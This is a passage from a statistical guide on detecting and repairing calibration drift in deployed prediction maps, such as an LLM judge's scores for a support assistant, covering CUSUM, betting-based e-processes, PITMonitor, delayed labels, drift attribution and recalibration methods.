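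A Bonferroni correction for 52 weekly tests brings the yearly risk of a false alarm back to 5%, but each test still uses only one week's labels. With a residual standard deviation of 0.2, a mean residual of −0.05 is 1.8 standard errors from zero, and the corrected test requires 3.3. The test would detect the drift in about one week out of sixteen.

Testing after every label can also produce many false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, reran a 5% test on a rolling window after each new observation, which the paper describes as standard industry practice. The data were gaps between an LLM judge's scores and human ratings of the same items. The test raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams for assistant answers and 67% for summaries, even though each stream had only about 240 observations.

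### Control charts and ADWIN

Control charts, which come from factory quality control, can build up evidence from one observation to the next. The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which dates from 1954, keeps a running total C. To detect a map that has become too optimistic, the company updates C after each label:

new C = max(0, old C + f(S) − Y − k).

The allowance k is usually set to half the error worth detecting. Without drift, k keeps pulling C back towards zero. With k = 0.025 and a mean residual of −0.05, C rises by about 0.025 per label until it crosses an alarm level h.

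A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm, so its designer chooses h to make the average time between false alarms acceptably long. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, setting h to 4.6 gives an average of about 13,000 labels between false alarms, or five years at 50 labels a week. The chart would then detect the five-point drift after about 160 labels. These figures depend on the assumptions about the residuals, so a team that doubts those assumptions has to set h using drift-free data.

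Li did this for Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, using 60 drift-free streams. This kept false alarms to 8% on assistant answers and 3% on summaries. But when a slightly more lenient judge replaced the original, Page–Hinkley detected the change in only 8% of streams of assistant answers and 40% of streams of summaries. A betting method, described below, detected it in 97% and 83%.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent values and compares the average of the older part with that of the newer part at many possible split points, so it doesn't need a fixed comparison period. The window grows until the two averages at some split differ by more than a threshold. ADWIN then drops the older values and signals a change. It limits the chance of a false alarm within one window, but not over the whole stream, because the number of comparisons keeps growing.

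### Betting against the map

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that the company can check after every label. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the map is wrong. Before seeing each outcome, the gambler chooses a stake b, and afterwards multiplies the money W by

1 + b(Y − f(S)).

For outcomes between 0 and 1, the residual lies between −1 and 1, so W can't go negative if b also lies between −1 and 1. A negative b increases W when outcomes are worse than predicted, and a positive b increases it when they are better.

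If the map is right, the next residual averages zero whatever happened before. The multiplier therefore averages 1, and so does W after any number of labels. Now suppose the gambler stops as soon as W reaches 20. Fair bets can't raise the expected money above $1, even with a clever stopping rule. Since the gambler holds at least $20 whenever W gets that far,

20 × P(W ever reaches 20) ≤ 1,

so the probability is at most 5%. In general, the chance that W ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality after Jean Ville, who published it in 1939. It needs no assumption about the shape of the residuals and sets no limit on the number of looks.

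The company doesn't know which way the map will drift, so it runs one process with b = 0.5 and another with b = −0.5. It raises an alarm when either reaches 40, which gives each a false-alarm risk of at most 2.5%.

Suppose the map starts to overstate outcomes by five points, so the residuals have a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With b = −0.5, the quantity b(Y − f(S)) averages 0.025, and its average square is 0.25 × (0.04 + 0.0025) = 0.0106. Because log(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2, each label adds about

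0.025 − 0.0106/2 = 0.0197

to the logarithm of W. Reaching 40 takes log 40 = 3.69, so the alarm comes after about 3.69/0.0197 ≈ 190 labels, or four weeks at 50 a week. Chance can easily move this by 70 labels either way.

The best stake depends on how noisy the outcomes are. The table gives the approximate wait for the same five-point drift. The last column uses the support map with its yes-or-no outcomes and assumes that the solved share falls by five points at every score.

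| Stake b | Graded outcomes, σ = 0.2 | Yes-or-no outcomes, σ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 400 labels (8 weeks) | 540 labels (11 weeks) |
| −0.3 | 280 labels (6 weeks) | 460 labels (9 weeks) |
| −0.5 | 190 labels (4 weeks) | 650 labels (13 weeks) |
| −1.0 | 130 labels (3 weeks) | Usually never |

In the bottom right cell, the gambler is right about the drift but stakes so much that the losses outweigh the gains. Li uses earlier data to set each stake at roughly the average gap divided by the average squared gap. Another option is to split the starting dollar among several stakes and add up the winnings. The average of several e-processes is also an e-process, so the total needs no further correction.

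The stake may also depend on the score, as long as the company chooses it before seeing the outcome. Under prompt D, errors at different scores cancelled, so a gambler who bet equally on every conversation would not have made money, but one who bet only on conversations with a score of 3 would have.

### Drift after a quiet period

A gambler who bets against a correct map slowly loses wealth, W. With b = −0.5 and σ = 0.2, each label lowers log W by about 0.005 on average, so after six months without drift at 50 labels a week, W has fallen from 1 to about 0.0015. If the map then drifts by five points, the alarm takes ten weeks instead of the four it would take starting from W = 1.

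One solution is to give the gambler a new dollar every week and track the total. Without drift, the expected total grows by $1 a week, so with an alarm level of $260, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 260 weeks. In the five-point example, the dollar staked in the week the drift begins would reach $260 in about six weeks, however long the quiet period was. This changes the guarantee, because the process, like a control chart, will eventually raise a false alarm.

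### Adding a tolerance

A monitor, like a one-off test, needs a tolerance because with enough labels it can detect errors too small to matter. If the true mean residual is −0.01 from the start, a betting test with adaptive stakes could raise an alarm after about 3,000 labels, or a little over a year.

To avoid this, the company can test whether the map overstates outcomes by more than a tolerance δ. The multiplier becomes

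1 + b(Y − f(S) + δ), with b negative.

This bet makes money on average only if the mean residual is below −δ. A second bet on 1 + b(Y − f(S) − δ), with b positive, detects when f(S) understates the outcome. With δ = 0.02, the five-point drift in the graded example takes about 370 labels to detect instead of 190, because only the three points beyond δ count as evidence.

Valentin gives 0.01 to 0.05 as typical tolerances for safety checks on forecasts, and Li uses 0.05 when monitoring a product's quality. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also includes a tolerance. It combines a few true labels with many predicted ones and raises an alarm when a system's average loss since launch exceeds the original level by more than the tolerance. An alarm does not necessarily mean that calibration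 has failed, because a system can get worse while the map from its scores to outcomes stays right.

If a monitor raises no alarm, that is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Valentin ran an e-process on a simulated robot that estimated its own position while an unmodelled drift pushed it off course. Over 500 steps, the e-process raised an alarm in 3 of 20 runs at the standard drift and 9 of 20 at double the drift.

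### PITMonitor

Some models predict a whole distribution for each case instead of an average. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) proposes PITMonitor, an e-process for these models. It converts each outcome into its probability integral transform (PIT), the share of the predicted distribution that lies below the outcome. If a model predicts sales with a normal distribution that has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and actual sales are 110, the PIT is 0.84. A calibrated model produces PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1, while an overconfident one produces too many near the ends.

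PITMonitor doesn't ask whether the PITs are evenly spread, only whether their distribution has changed:

1. It ranks each new PIT among all the PITs so far and converts the rank into a number between 0 and 1. While nothing changes, every rank is equally likely.
2. It keeps a histogram of the earlier ranks and bets that the next one will fall where earlier ones were most frequent. The multiplier is the height of the histogram at the new rank, on a scale where an even spread has height 1.
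3. It divides the starting dollar among all possible start times, giving the share 1/(t(t + 1)) to bets that begin at observation t. These shares add up to 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 without a change is still at most 5%.

The alarm can therefore go off when a model's calibration improves, but it won't if the calibration is bad and stays the same. The support company's map predicts only an average. That is enough for a yes-or-no outcome, because the average determines the whole distribution, but for graded outcomes or revenue the company would also have to predict the spread.

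Farran tested PITMonitor on FriedmanDrift, a synthetic benchmark, using 10,000 streams, each with 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after it. The change was abrupt, gradual, or local and expanding, meaning it began in part of the input space and spread. The other detectors came from a standard software library and ran with default settings.

| Detector | False alarms before the change | Changes detected (abrupt, gradual, local) | Average delay in observations (abrupt, gradual, local) |
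|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 96.2%, 96.2% | 77, 189, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 99.1%, 99.1% | 27, 27, 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 94.0%, 52.5% | 60, 168, 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 90.0%, 22.0% | 405, 666, 2,050 |

Four other detectors, including Page–Hinkley at 99.6%, raised false alarms in more than 90% of streams. Page–Hinkley's high rate is probably due more to its default settings than to the method, since it raised few false alarms after Li tuned it.

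ADWIN did better than PITMonitor on every measure in the table. For both methods, detections and false alarms add up to 100%, so each found the change in every stream where it hadn't already raised a false alarm. The practical difference is the delay, which is largest for the local change. At 50 labels a week, a delay of 115 observations is just over two weeks, and a delay of 1,919 is about nine months.

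PITMonitor's advantage is that its limit on false alarms holds over an unlimited period. ADWIN's 0.9% false-alarm rate was measured over 2,500 observations from one benchmark. If that rate held, ADWIN would take about 14,000 labels to reach a 5% risk of a false alarm, or more than five years at 50 labels a week. A company with so few labels may reasonably prefer ADWIN because it detects drift faster, after checking its false-alarm rate on the company's own drift-free data. PITMonitor's guarantee matters more for a stream with thousands of labels a day.

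PITMonitor also estimates when a change began. Its average error was 1.2 observations for abrupt changes and 6.8 for gradual ones, but more than 1,800 for local ones, where it tended to pick the strongest phase of the change instead of its beginning. Farran warns that the method may miss a change that follows a long stable period, because the histogram has settled by then and the new values gradually become part of the comparison group.

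### Separating level from slope in loan models

When mortgage rates fall, many borrowers refinance and repay early. A lender's model may then underestimate the number of early repayments while still identifying which loans are most likely to be among them. Xu's monitor separates these two kinds of error. For a loan with predicted log-odds θ, it assumes that the true log-odds in a given month are

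α + βθ.

The level α shifts every loan's log-odds by the same amount, and the slope β describes how strongly the outcome follows the prediction. The earlier change in base rate, which multiplied the odds at every score by 0.44, changed only α.

Comparing loans within a month removes α. Suppose that two loans have predicted log-odds of −4 and −3, and that exactly one is repaid early. The probability that it was the second loan is

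e^(α − 3β)/(e^(α − 4β) + e^(α − 3β)) = e^β/(1 + e^β),

which is 0.73 if β is 1 and 0.62 if β is 0.5, whatever the value of α. Xu extends this calculation to a whole month's loans, given the number repaid, and multiplies the monthly results into an e-process for the slope. If the slope stays above a tolerated minimum, the chance that the process ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A separate process watches the level.

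Xu applied both processes to Freddie Mac mortgages, checking 20,000 loans each month from 2016 to August 2025. The level process raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. The slope process raised no alarm for either model, so the lender would have had reason to correct the level but no evidence that the slope had fallen below tolerance. Another rule, which tests for any change in slope, did signal a fall for the unchanged model in April 2018.

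A monitor that ignores the level is slower to detect a change in slope. In simulations with 4,000 loans a month, a restarted version of the slope process took a median of 45 months to detect a drop in slope from 1 to 0.55. A CUSUM chart took 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in 81% of simulations where the level changed by a large amount and the slope stayed the same. The slower monitor makes sense if a slope alarm leads to an expensive model review and a level alarm only to a quick correction.

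### Outcomes that arrive late

The support company has to wait seven days for each outcome, so it places a week of bets before the first one is settled. This is harmless if the outcomes are independent, but one event can affect a whole week of them. If each bet multiplies the money by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the expected product after ten independent bets is 1. If a single service outage makes all ten bets win or lose together, the product is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, half the time. Its expected value is then about 29, so the product is no longer a valid measure of evidence, even though each bet is fair.

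Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, handle outcomes that arrive h periods late by splitting the observations into h streams, multiplying only within each stream, and averaging the results. With one label a day and a seven-day wait, there would be one stream for each day of the week. To allow checking at any time, the method averages the highest value each stream has reached and multiplies the alarm level by e × log h, where e is about 2.72. For seven streams, the level rises from 20 to 106. Detection is much slower because the alarm level is higher and each stream gets only a seventh of the labels.

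If outcomes are independent, a single stream is enough. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves this for a related monitor, provided that the delay is independent of the outcome. The team must process labels in the order they arrive and fix its stake before seeing each batch.

The support company could easily break the condition about delays. It learns of a failure as soon as the customer comes back, which may be on day two, but it needs the full seven days to confirm a success. If the company enters labels as soon as it has them, the failures come first, and with b = −0.5 about 22 typical failures in a row are enough to cause a false alarm. The company should hold every label until day seven and then enter them together.

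### Outcomes that the score has changed

Acting on a score can change the outcome the company uses to check it. Suppose the company phones everyone with a score of 1 or 2, and the calls fix half the unsolved problems. The solved share rises from 0.10 to 0.55 at a score of 1, and from 0.25 to 0.63 at a score of 2. The mean residual over all conversations becomes +0.11, and the monitor raises an alarm although the map still correctly predicts what happens without a call. If the company refitted the map to these outcomes, both predictions would rise above the cut-off of 0.40, and the company would stop phoning the customers who most need help.

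Hospitals have the same problem. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, cite a system that warns of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. Its alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner, so outcomes among treated patients no longer show what would have happened under standard care. A monitor could use only the untreated patients, but they mostly have low predicted risk, and which patients go untreated changes as doctors' trust in the system changes. Using only these patients can therefore bias overall measures such as the error rate.

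Feng and colleagues show that monitoring calibration among untreated patients is valid under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction, treatment doesn't depend on what would have happened without treatment. The second is that doctors can use information the model lacks, as long as the resulting bias at each prediction stays constant over time. For example, if untreated patients always do five points better than all patients with the same prediction, the five points cancel in comparisons between months. This second condition would fail if doctors got better at spotting patients whose risk the model underestimates.

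One calibration monitor is a CUSUM chart with alarm limits that adjust as the mix of patients changes. On hospital records, it raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a fixed model that predicted nausea after surgery. A repeatedly retrained version of the model stayed well calibrated.

Monitoring untreated cases can't detect drift at scores where every case is treated, and the support company calls every customer with a score of 1 or 2. If it calls after the seven days have passed, the agent can start by asking whether the problem is already solved and record the answer as Y. If it calls sooner, it has to leave some low-scoring customers uncalled at random. Leaving out 5% would provide 140 outcomes a month unaffected by a call, but about 114 of those customers would have unsolved problems and not be called.

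### Drift in one group

A monitor that pools all conversations can miss a decline among a few of them. A ten-point drop for Spanish speakers, who make up a quarter of conversations, moves the overall mean residual by only 2.5 points. In tests by Li with a decline limited to one topic, an e-process for each quality criterion over all topics never detected it, even with 30% of items labelled. Separate processes for each combination of topic and criterion did. (The labels came from an expensive LLM judge, which checked a cheap one.)

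With 30 groups, the Bonferroni correction multiplies the alarm level by 30, from 40 to 1,200. Because W grows exponentially under drift, this only about doubles the labels needed in the affected group. The bigger problem is that each group gets few labels. Li also tried labelling more cases in a topic as evidence against it grew. This kept labelling close to the minimum when nothing was wrong, but detection took longer, and on the faintest drift it only matched a fixed labelling rate with the same budget. Varying the rate also means the residuals need weights, as in any sample with unequal chances of selection.

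### A monitoring specification

Before launch, the company can write its choices on one page. This example covers only overstatement, the error that would make the company claim too much.

| Item | Support company's choice |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Problem solved within seven days, recorded before any phone call |
| Label rate | 50 conversations a week, chosen at random and entered after seven days |
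| Tolerance | Overstatement of up to two points |
| Stakes | A new dollar each week, half on b = −0.2 and half on b = −0.5 |
| Alarm level | $260 in total, for an average of at least five years before a false alarm |
| Expected delay | About seven weeks for a ten-point overstatement, up to ten months for a five-point one |
| Owner | A named manager who receives the alarm and can withdraw published figures |

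The company should decide how long an expected delay it can accept before it sets the labelling budget. If a five-point error would change a decision, ten months is too long, and 200 labels a week would cut the wait to about twelve weeks. If only a ten-point error matters, 50 labels a week is enough. The owner also needs instructions for the first day after an alarm, because the alarm shows that the residuals have moved but not whether the customers, the judge or the assistant changed.

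## Finding what changed and re-estimating the map

After an alarm, the support company knows that its map has stopped working but not why. The quickest place to start is a record of what changed and when. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes lineage metadata, which lists the sources and transformations behind each input and lets engineers trace a fault to the table or pipeline run that introduced it. Tracing locates the component responsible but doesn't measure its effect. The company's log might show that the provider updated the judge in July and that a Spanish service opened in August, either of which could explain the alarm.

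### Anchor sets

To measure each effect, the company needs an anchor set, a fixed collection of old cases with stored scores and labels. If today's judge gives these cases a different average score, the judge must have changed, because the questions and answers haven't.

Li uses human-labelled items, called anchors, to tell whether the judge has changed or the product has got worse. An expensive LLM judge supplies the outcome, so a stricter judge makes the product look worse. For every five new items, the monitor re-scores one of 200 anchors and updates a betting test of whether the gap between the judge's labels and the human labels has changed. If the anchor alarm sounds before the product alarm, or within a set number of items after it, Li attributes the change to the judge.

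Li tested the rule by telling the same model to grade more strictly, which lowered most scores for assistant answers by 0.04 to 0.15. With a wait of 300 items, the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. With a wait of 50, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29. The anchors also have to be re-scored often enough to provide evidence quickly. In a simulated judge change, re-scoring one of 50 anchors every 20 items was so slow that the rule attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The support company can avoid this delay by re-scoring every anchor on the day a new judge version appears, since that requires only cheap judge calls.

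When both of Li's alarms sound within the waiting period, the rule always attributes the change to the judge, so it can miss a real decline in the product that happens at the same time. The human labels on the anchors also stay fixed. If people's standards rise and an update moves the judge in the same direction, the gap between the judge and those labels will grow even though the judge now agrees better with current users. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

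### Dividing the shift

A verdict doesn't show how much each change contributed. To measure this, the company changes one thing at a time. Customers can't experience an old conversation afresh, so suppose a panel of raters provides the labels. The raters read each conversation, along with anything the customer sent in the next seven days, and grade how fully the assistant solved the problem from 0 to 1. The company has 400 anchors from March and 400 newly graded conversations from September.

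| Cases | Judge | Raters | Average prediction | Average grade | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | March | March | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Anchors | September | March | 0.63 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| Anchors | September | September | 0.63 | 0.58 | −0.05 |
| New cases | September | September | 0.66 | 0.58 | −0.08 |

Re-scoring the anchors moves the mean residual by −0.03, and re-grading them moves it by another −0.02. The remaining −0.03 comes from the new cases, meaning new questions, new answers or both.

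The share left over for the new cases is the least certain. If the new judge changes individual predictions with a standard deviation of 0.10, the judge's share has a standard error of 0.005, because both sides of the comparison use the same conversations. If individual grades change with a standard deviation of 0.15, the raters' share has a standard error of 0.008. The new cases' share includes both errors plus the sampling error of the September residuals, so its standard error is about 0.013. The estimate of −0.03 is just over two standard errors from zero.

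The shares of the judge and the raters add up whichever is measured first, because re-scoring changes only the prediction and re-grading changes only the grade. This fails if the raters can see the judge's score. The share for the cases may depend on the order. Suppose the March judge is still available, and its scores for the September conversations give a mean residual of −0.03. The new judge then accounts for −0.05 on the September conversations but only −0.03 on the anchors, perhaps because it overrates long answers and there are now more of them. The new cases contribute −0.01 when measured with the old judge and −0.03 when measured with the new one.

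Neither order is more correct. A common compromise, the Shapley value, averages each contribution over all the orders, which here gives −0.04 for the judge, −0.02 for the raters and −0.02 for the cases. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies this to models that outline lesions in brain scans of 53 patients with multiple sclerosis. When the people drawing the reference outlines changed, the method attributed 7.4% of change (±8.9 points) to the annotators and 1.6% (±7.1 points) to how the images were acquired. Both margins are larger than the estimates themselves, so even a sensible division can be too noisy to act on.

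The company can divide the share for new cases further. Running today's assistant on the March questions separates new answers from new questions. For a change in the mix of customers, economists have long used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which dates from 1973 and which *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) cites as a forerunner of its own method. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a similar formula for a model's average loss. Applied to residuals in groups such as languages, it becomes

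change = Σ (new share − old share) × old residual + Σ new share × (new residual − old residual).

Suppose that, with September's judge and raters, the anchors have a mean residual of −0.03 in English and −0.11 in Spanish, and a quarter of them are in Spanish. The overall mean is then −0.05, as in the table. If half the new conversations are in Spanish, the change in mix alone lowers the mean to −0.07. So the language mix accounts for −0.02 of the cases' share, and changes within each language account for the remaining −0.01.

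### Changed preferences or changed rater habits

September's raters graded the anchors 0.02 lower than March's did. Users may have come to expect more, in which case a map fitted to the new grades would be right. But the raters may instead have drifted from their instructions, and the new map would then reproduce their labelling error.

The company can run some checks with the panel alone. It should mix anchors with new conversations and hide the dates, so that raters can't treat old answers differently. If two of the ten raters account for the whole fall, habit is the more likely cause. The company can also retrain the panel on the written rules and graded examples from March. If grades on the anchors then return to 0.60, the raters had drifted, but if the grades stay at 0.58, the same words may now mean something stricter to everyone.

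New raters are not a neutral check because, like people who joined Chatbot Arena later, they may have harsher current tastes as well as a fresh reading of the rules.

The company can get the most direct evidence by asking a sample of customers to grade the anchor conversations in March and a comparable sample to grade them in September. If customers gave an average of 0.62 both times while the panel's grades fell, the raters changed. If the customers' average also fell by about 0.02, preferences probably changed. If customers now contact the company again more often after answers like those that used to satisfy them, their standards may have risen, although a new contact channel could have the same effect.

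If habits changed, the company can retrain the raters and add 0.02 to September's grades in the meantime. The map then accounts for the remaining −0.06. If preferences changed, the company should refit the map to the new grades for decisions about current customers, but keep using the March standard to measure whether the assistant has improved.

### The ladder of repairs

The company can correct for the new judge without new labels by having it score the labelled conversations from March and refitting the map to their existing labels. Correcting for the new cases usually requires new labels, and the number depends on how much of the map the company re-estimates.

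For a yes-or-no outcome, the two smallest repairs work on the log-odds of the old prediction:

log-odds of new prediction = a + b × log-odds of old prediction.

Fixing b at 1 and estimating only a shifts the intercept. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke patients, calls this recalibration in the large and recommends it when the outcome has become more or less common. It corrects for the base-rate change described earlier, which multiplied the odds at every score by 4/9. Setting a to log(4/9) = −0.81 lowers f(4) from 0.80 to 0.64. Estimating both a and b also corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough.

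The table gives the approximate number of labels needed for the graded outcome, where both repairs can use a straight line instead of log-odds. These numbers are based on a residual standard deviation of 0.2, predictions spread as in the original support data, and a target standard error of 0.02 at every score.

| Repair | Labels | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | 100 | An error of the same size at every score | Errors that differ between scores |
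| Refit intercept and slope | 380 | Also predictions that are too extreme or too timid | Bends and reversals |
| Refit all five values | 500, spread evenly over the scores | Any error that depends only on the score | A score that no longer separates good answers from bad |
| Replace the judge and fit a new map | 500; old ones will do if cases and standards haven't changed | A score that has lost its information | Changed raters |
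| Withdraw level claims | None | Stops the company from publishing wrong figures | The map stays wrong |

Landesberg and Narayan recommend withdrawing level claims by default, which gives the company time to collect labels. The company can keep ranking policies only if the map's error is similar for all of them, and it has to check this for each one.

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tried most of these updating methods on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted the model on 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009, updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015, and tested each version on the next quarter's patients. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal.

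| Quarterly update | Numbers estimated | Brier score, slope (latest quarter's data) | Brier score, slope (latest eight quarters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.118, 0.79 | 0.118, 0.79 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113, 0.76 | 0.113, 0.80 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113, 0.77 | 0.113, 0.92 |
| Full refit | 15 | 0.118, 0.02 | 0.113, 0.76 |

With one quarter's data, the full refit had to estimate 15 numbers from about 60 deaths. Its predictions were so extreme that the calibration slope fell almost to zero, and it did no better overall than leaving the model alone. With eight quarters of data, it only matched the simpler repairs on the Brier score. These data suited an intercept shift, because mortality had fallen from 17.8% to 13.2%. Refitting would have suited them better if the change had been in which patients were at risk.

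One way to choose the repair is with a statistical test. The closed testing procedure in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* compares the original model with a full refit and keeps the original unless the refit fits significantly better. Otherwise it checks in turn whether a new intercept, or a new intercept and slope, is enough. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* applies the same procedure to patients receiving a new heart valve. The procedure is not a complete safeguard. On the transplant data, it updated the model in 12 of 24 quarters, five times with a full refit on a single quarter's deaths, and its predictions had a slope of 0.12.

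### How far back to use labels

Old labels reduce noise but describe a relationship that has since changed. Suppose the company collects r labels a week, the residuals have variance v, and the mean residual drifts by d a week. The company shifts the intercept by the average residual of the last w weeks.

That average comes from rw labels, so its sampling variance is v/(rw). The labels are on average w/2 weeks old, so the estimate lags behind the current value by dw/2. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the lag:

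v/(rw) + d²w²/4.

Lengthening the window reduces the first term and increases the second. At the best window the derivative is zero:

−v/(rw²) + d²w/2 = 0, which gives w³ = 2v/(rd²).

With r = 50, v = 0.04 and d = 0.005, w³ is 0.08/0.00125 = 64, so the best window is four weeks.

| Window | Sampling error | Lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.028 | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| 2 weeks | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.021 |
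| 4 weeks | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| 8 weeks | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| 13 weeks | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Because the formula takes a cube root, the best window changes less than proportionally with its inputs. Collecting four times as many labels shortens it only from four weeks to two and a half. An error in d also does little harm, which helps because d is hard to measure. A line fitted to 12 weekly averages estimates it with a standard error of about 0.0024. If the true drift were half the assumed 0.005, the best window would be 6.3 weeks, but using four would raise the combined error only from 0.014 to 0.015.

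Fitting more values requires a longer window. The average sampling variance of a map with k free values is about k times as large as with one, so w³ is multiplied by k. Refitting all five values of the support map would require a window of almost seven weeks. The transplant results fit this pattern, since a longer window helped the full refit a great deal and the intercept shift hardly at all.

Outcomes take seven days to arrive, which makes every label a week older and shortens the best window for the intercept to about 3.4 weeks. The formula assumes steady drift, so after a sudden break, such as a new judge version, the company should drop the labels from before the break or have the new judge re-score those cases.

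### Continuous recalibration

A company could adjust the map after every label instead of waiting for an alarm. Gupta and Ramdas (2023) do this for yes-or-no outcomes in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* by updating a and b in the log-odds formula.

The method's guarantee concerns log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. For any sequence of outcomes, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed a and b, chosen with hindsight, by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. For a year of the support company's labels (2,600) and the narrowest range of corrections that the theorem covers, the excess is at most about 0.08 per label. This bound is loose, since the original map beats a constant prediction of 0.60 by only 0.21. Matching the best fixed correction also does not guarantee calibration, because the best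 a and b may still be wrong at most scores if the true relationship bends.

Calibeating, a technique from Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart, adds a second correction. It groups predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with the average of past outcomes in its bin. If past outcomes averaged 0.85 when the prediction was between 0.7 and 0.8, the next prediction in that range becomes 0.85. Gupta and Ramdas prove that this loses little of the predictions' ability to separate cases, but they don't prove that it achieves calibration.

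Another version does come with a calibration guarantee, even against an opponent who picks outcomes to embarrass the forecaster. It chooses randomly between neighbouring values, so the opponent can't know the exact forecast in advance. With bins of width ε, the expected calibration error after T labels is at most

ε/2 + 2/(ε√T).

With bins of width 0.1, the bound is 0.44 after a year of the company's labels, so it guarantees almost nothing. Reducing it to 0.10 would take 160,000 labels. The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole record, so predictions that are too high in spring can cancel out predictions that are too low in autumn.

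The methods did better in practice than these bounds suggest. On four public datasets that Gupta and Ramdas reordered to create drift, online Platt scaling with binned averages had the lowest calibration error. But refitting a and b at regular intervals on all the labels so far did almost as well as updating them after each label, so a company with 50 labels a week would probably gain little from updating after every one.

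Continuous recalibration can also hide a failing proxy. In one of Gupta and Ramdas's simulations, the inputs drifted until the original model's predictions ran opposite to the truth. The online correction inverted them, which restored both accuracy and calibration. If this happened in a product, nobody looking at the calibrated output would notice that higher scores now meant worse answers, and a team using the raw scores to select answers would be choosing the bad ones. If a score loses all its information, the correction shrinks every prediction towards the overall average, so the output stays calibrated but no longer distinguishes between individual cases.

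To detect this, the company can record b each week and investigate if it approaches zero or turns negative. It can also track what Gupta and Ramdas call sharpness, which is the squared outcome rate of each case's bin, averaged over all cases. Sharpness is 0.45 for the original support map and 0.36 for a map that predicts 0.60 for everyone. If it falls from 0.45 towards 0.36 while the solved share stays at 0.60, the judge is separating cases less well. The monitor should also keep testing a frozen copy of the map, because the residuals of a map that is updated every day will stay near zero even during a slow drift.

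### Retain, recalibrate or refit

Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, treat the choice of repair as an investment decision. A team can retain the model, refit it, or recalibrate, which in their paper means correcting a final estimate with a few new labels, as PPI++ does, and leaves the model itself unchanged. They score each option by

−(expected squared error) − (λ/2) × (variance from risk) − (θ/2) × (variance from ambiguity).

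Risk is ordinary sampling variation. Ambiguity is uncertainty about how far the model has decayed, and so about how well a correction will work. The weights λ and θ express how much the team dislikes each. The team can set them so that the rule is unlikely to recommend any action just after training, when there has been little time for drift.

The paper's electricity example has a clear break in 1997, when the grid of New South Wales joined that of neighbouring Victoria and the measured relationship between price and demand more than doubled. The rule selected recalibration before the merger and refitting after it. Over the following month, the mean squared error was 1.37 with the old model, 0.73 with recalibration and 0.08 with a refit. For a hypothetical data centre with a bill of $33.3 million, cost forecasting errors totalled about $1.26 million, $0.84 million and $0.41 million respectively.

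Hoffman and colleagues also re-examined Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches and badly overestimated them in the 2012–13 season. With data up to mid-2008, refitting was the better choice under few settings of λ and θ. A year later it was better under about half of them, and by 2011 under nearly all. The costs in this example are guesses, because Google published none.

The framework assumes that a refitted model will be as accurate as the original was when new. This favours refitting, especially soon after a break, when there are few new cases to learn from. The transplant study shows what can happen when the assumption fails.

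Re-estimating a judge's map takes very little computing, and labels are the main cost, so a simpler comparison is often enough. With 200 new labels and v = 0.04, an intercept shift has a sampling variance of 0.0002, and refitting five values has an average sampling variance of about 0.001. Refitting is better if the errors left after the shift have a mean square above 0.0008, the difference between the two variances, which means a typical error of more than about three points.

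### Evidence before adopting a correction

A repair that looks right on the labels that suggested it may fail on later ones. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections*, proposes a running test of whether a correction predicts better than the old model. The team fixes the correction in advance. After each new outcome, it multiplies the evidence by

(probability under the correction)/(probability under the old map).

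The base-rate correction, for example, lowers the prediction at a score of 4 from 0.80 to 0.64. Each solved problem multiplies the evidence for it by 0.64/0.80 = 0.8, and each unsolved one by 0.36/0.20 = 1.8. If the old map is right, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 1, so the running product is an e-process, like the monitor's, and has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20. If the correction is right, the product takes about 44 labelled conversations with that score to reach 20. If the product falls below 1/20 instead, the company can reject the correction in favour of the old map.

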